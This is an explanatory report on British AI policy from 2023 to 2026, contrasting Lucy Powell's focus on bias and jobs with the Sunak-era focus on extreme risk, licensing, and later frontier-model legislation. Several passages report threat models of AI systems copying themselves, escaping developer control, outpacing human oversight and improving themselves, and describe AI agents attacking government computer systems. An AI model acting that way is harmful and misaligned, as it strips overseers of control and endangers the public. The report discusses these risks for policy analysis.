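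British ministers have started to treat entry-level work as a separate problem. In July 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government had published an assessment in January of AI's effects on the labour market, and that a new AI Economics Institute would extend the analysis. According to Westminster Brief's *Employment* (2026), the minister listed AI training for 10 million people, £187 million for digital skills, and £20 million for an alliance of employers, unions and young people to redesign early-career jobs in technology. These programmes broadly match the active state that Powell asked for, but they deal with skills and young workers rather than places, which were the subject of the comparison with deindustrialisation.

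## Where the two framings agreed and where they parted

Powell did not dismiss existential risk in her April 2023 speech, in her interviews that June or in the text of her July speech. She differed from Sunak and the AI companies in what she stressed. She cited medicines and nuclear power as examples of industries that governments already license. Her choice of nuclear power suggests she may have thought AI could cause a disaster, though she did not say what kind.

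### Labour and the Bletchley summit

Others in Labour attacked the government's interest in extreme risk, but only after Powell had left the digital post. UKTN's *Labour slams ‘tech bro’ Sunak’s approach to AI* covers the party's conference in October 2023, three weeks before the summit at Bletchley Park. Alex Davies-Jones, the shadow minister for technology and the digital economy, said the summit had "lost its way a little bit". She wanted ministers to worry less about AI "blowing up the world" and more about jobs, data privacy, disinformation and bias. Matt Rodda, the shadow minister for AI, called safety "really important". His main complaint, unlike Powell's, was that the summit neglected AI's economic potential.

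Labour Together, a think tank close to the party leadership, published its own criticism on the day the summit opened. In *AI-pocalypse?*, Middleton and Innes argued that the leaders at Bletchley would overlook the effect technology was already having in Britain. In their poll, 82% of voters were concerned about AI spreading misinformation, 73% about job losses and 72% about its use to monitor or control people at work, with existential risk in fourth place.

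Two of those top three concerns were also Powell's. But a poll measures how worried people are, and most voters cannot judge how likely a catastrophe is. Respondents could also hold several worries at once, so fourth place does not mean they were indifferent. Attitudes also depended heavily on the question. Only 11% were more excited than concerned about AI in general, yet 69% supported using it to predict hospital admissions.

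### Licensing large models

Many people who feared catastrophe also wanted Powell's main proposal, a licence for building large language models. She suggested an arm's-length public body could run the scheme. She thought the scheme more substantial than the government's white paper, which, she told Tech Monitor, left individual regulators "to think about their own areas".

Three weeks earlier Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. He wanted models tested for, among other things, the ability to copy themselves and escape their developer's control. Powell wanted inspectors to look for discrimination and copyright violations. A single regulator could do both jobs, but it would need very different tests, because a model could pass either inspection and fail the other. To look for bias, an inspector might give a model pairs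 of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores. To look for extreme risks, the inspector would check whether the model could help someone make a pathogen or break into a power company's network.

The timing of oversight also matters. Powell spoke to the Guardian about a licence to build models and to Tech Monitor about scrutiny before release. The difference matters little for bias, because a biased hiring model cannot reject applicants until someone uses it. But a model that might escape control could be dangerous while its developer is still training it or using it privately, so an inspection just before release could come too late.

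Inspectors could catch some bias before release. The government researchers who demonstrated class bias at Bletchley needed only the model and some well-chosen questions. But bias also depends on how people use a model. Suppose a model treats men and women alike in every test and receives its licence. A recruitment firm uses it to sort applications from 200 men and 200 women, and tells it to reject anyone who has spent more than a year out of work. If 10% of the men and 30% of the women have such a gap, often because they were caring for children, 180 men and 140 women remain. Inspectors could not have found this bias in the model, because the firm's instruction caused it.

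Police facial recognition raises the same problem, because the program's bias depended heavily on the threshold that the forces chose. Neither that program nor the formula that marked down pupils in 2020 was a large language model, so the licence Powell described would not have covered either of these examples from her own April speech. She did not rule out controls on particular uses of AI, according to Tech Monitor, but repeatedly declined to endorse the EU's approach, which relies on them.

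Her comparisons with medicines and nuclear power also point to different kinds of regulation. A medicines regulator approves a drug for particular conditions and keeps collecting reports of side effects once it is on sale. A similar system for AI could deal with bias fairly well, but someone would have to list the approved uses of a product that people can use for almost anything. With nuclear power, most of the danger comes from building and running the plant, so it makes sense to license the operator. That is closer to the case for licensing developers whose models might be dangerous in themselves.

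### The criticisms of Powell's plan

Powell had trouble explaining the details on BBC radio's World at One that week. The presenter, Sarah Montague, asked why Labour had said so little about AI before, and whether Sunak was already doing what Powell wanted, since he was in Washington to discuss AI with President Biden. Powell replied that Sunak had come to the subject late and published his AI strategy only two months earlier. Asked how licensing would work, she said "I don't have all the answers", and promised to quickly bring together a group of people to draw up "guard rails".

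Hardman's Spectator article *Labour's AI attack strategy comes unstuck* said that Powell did not sound fully up to date herself. Powell had told Montague that ChatGPT refused to write jokes about the Conservative Party when she tried it. Hardman admitted that most MPs knew no more about AI, and saw the interview as an example of Labour's habit of promising to do things better without explaining how. The criticism about detail was fair, because Powell had not said which models would need a licence or what would lead a regulator to refuse one. Without those details, it was unclear whether the scheme would cover a few companies or hundreds.

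Labour insiders also accused Powell of "freelancing" on AI, Tech Monitor reported. Sunak had created a new science and technology department in February, but Keir Starmer had not appointed anyone to shadow it, so several frontbenchers could claim the subject. Powell said Starmer did not want "to have to always jump to that tune" whenever Sunak reorganised the government. This explains the confusion but does not show that the party had agreed to her plan. In November 2023, Dawood found in *Will Labour grasp the opportunities of new technology?* that frontbenchers had discussed licensing but that Labour still had no full position on regulation, including whether to create a new regulator.

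Tech Monitor also noted that licensing featured heavily in the big technology companies' own discussions, which is a reason for suspicion, because a company with a large legal department can afford an inspection that would ruin a small competitor. One of Dawood's industry sources wanted a "tiered approach" for that reason, with lighter rules for smaller firms. Powell argued to business that Britain should set the rules first and attract companies "looking for certainty", as she had told the Commons in March. That reasonably answers the fear that regulation drives investment away, but not the fear that licensing would protect the leading companies.

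### Does extreme risk crowd out present harm?

In February 2024, after an inquiry into large language models, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of high-stakes AI safety. The committee wanted more attention to the technology's opportunities and to nearer risks. Much of Labour's criticism of the summit rested on the same idea, that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms.

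Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of catastrophe makes the public less concerned about problems such as bias. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States, and registered their plans in advance so that they could not choose a convenient analysis afterwards. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. People who read the catastrophe headlines became more worried about catastrophe but remained just as worried about immediate harms. Throughout, respondents were much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

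*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, took this as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". The evidence does go against it as a claim about public opinion. But a survey respondent can easily worry about two things at once, whereas a minister who assigns ten officials to one problem cannot assign the same ten to another. Reading a few headlines is also different from working for months on an international summit. Hoes, quoted by the University of Zurich, made the more careful claim that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

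Government spending gives some support to the Lords committee. In 2023 Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, complained to Tech Monitor that regulators lacked the money to carry out the white paper. In February 2024 the government gave them £10 million to develop their AI expertise, a tenth of the Foundation Model Taskforce's initial funding. These figures show the government's priorities, but not that regulators would have received more without the taskforce.

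More direct evidence comes from February 2025, when the Labour government renamed the taskforce's successor, the AI Safety Institute, as the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on serious risks such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons. The state's leading AI testing team therefore turned away from bias, the first item on Powell's list, while she was in the cabinet. But other government testing for bias continued, and the National Physical Laboratory published its work on police facial recognition that December.

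However much attention ministers have given to extreme risk, legislation has focused on present harms. Parliament changed the rules on automated decisions in 2025, and ministers have promised a law on live facial recognition. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech of October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan also took credit for banning the use of AI to make intimate images of women and girls without their consent. There is no comparable law on the most powerful models.

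People who fear extinction from AI may gain support by talking about other harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to produce lasting public action, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to picture exponential growth. They found that concern rises more when messages are about lost jobs, damaged relationships or mental health. Someone anxious about losing a job won't necessarily support safety tests for frontier models, but the two causes need not compete for supporters.

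### How near the extreme risks are

Powell's emphasis on present harms was easiest to defend if the extreme risks were a long way off. Matt Clifford's two-year warning rested on a guess about future models. The Lords committee thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years, and highly likely not to within ten.

The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley, was also cautious. Its January 2025 edition recorded broad agreement that AI systems could not yet escape human control, and wide disagreement about whether they would be able to within several years. The second edition, in February 2026, judged that they still lacked the necessary abilities but were improving in relevant areas, such as working for long periods without supervision.

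By the end of November 2026 the AI Security Institute was much more worried. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to the Prime Minister that companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence that this was speeding up development. They believed, "though [we] remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it (Self, 2026, *Burnham*). They saw "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also warned that clear signs of a sharp acceleration might appear only once it was under way, leaving little time to legislate.

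The letter is about control and does not estimate the probability of extinction. It still weakens the argument for leaving extreme risk until later, because it comes from people who test the models and say the acceleration has already started. In 2023, the case for urgency relied mainly on growth in computing power.

Some of the dangers that frontier researchers warned about have since become present harms. *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’* (Constantin, 2026) reported the Institute's finding that two OpenAI tools could break its hardest hacking test in five hours. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described reports of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, attacking government computer systems in Australia, Canada and the United States. In November a cyber-attack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which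 pays benefits to millions of people. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature suggested the attackers had used AI, although the investigation was still going on. An attack like this fits both framings because it can harm identifiable people now and comes from the growth in capability that the Bletchley summit was about.

### Labour's promised law on frontier models

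After Powell left the digital post, Peter Kyle took charge of Labour's AI policy as shadow science secretary. He stopped using the term "licences" but kept part of the idea, proposing that frontier developers be required to report to the government, test their models for safety and keep them secure, according to Dawood. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, was vaguer. Ministers would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation", but their list of bills included none on AI.

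They had still not introduced one by early December 2026. On 23 September, Narayan wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". At Labour's conference shortly afterwards, he said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He also claimed that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the data centres and its copyright law made it illegal to train a frontier model. John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that this overstated the law. A developer who copies without permission risks being sued by the copyright owners, but that is different from a ban on building the model. In his October speech, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

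Ministers have instead tried to add some powers over AI to a cyber security bill. They put forward an inspection clause on 19 October. Smith explains that if an energy company or data centre relies on a model, its developer could count as a critical supplier and face sanctions for refusing to cooperate. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a more modest purpose, to find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, with detailed rules to follow after consultation. Either way, the clause deals with cyber security, so it would not create a general licensing system for powerful models and would do little about a biased recruitment tool.

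In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Britain had no legislative framework for frontier AI and that the AI Security Institute depended on companies' voluntary cooperation. The ten gaps it listed include no power to halt a model's deployment, no compulsory incident reports, weak controls on models that companies use internally before release, and poor means of redress for people harmed by AI. The committee also called for a framework of digital rights. Its proposals come closer to combining Powell's concerns with Sunak's than anything either of them put forward in 2023.

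Burnham chose to seek an international agreement. On 30 November he told MPs that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called this "a dangerous tipping point". According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he wants countries to agree on human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and protection against misuse. He plans to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on these points when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, but no bill on frontier models.

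A week later Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, told the BBC that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear, Corbett (2026) reported in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. He opposed a legal duty to have frontier models independently tested before release, which is close to what Powell, now his cabinet colleague, had asked for in 2023. He worried mainly that companies would respond by keeping their best models out of Britain. Officials also feared that the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created, according to Constantin.

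Some evidence supports that worry. Research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, cited by Smith, found that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU, which has a comprehensive AI law. The difference of four percentage points roughly indicates how many more releases might be delayed or withheld under a British law, though companies might be quicker to abandon a smaller market. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.
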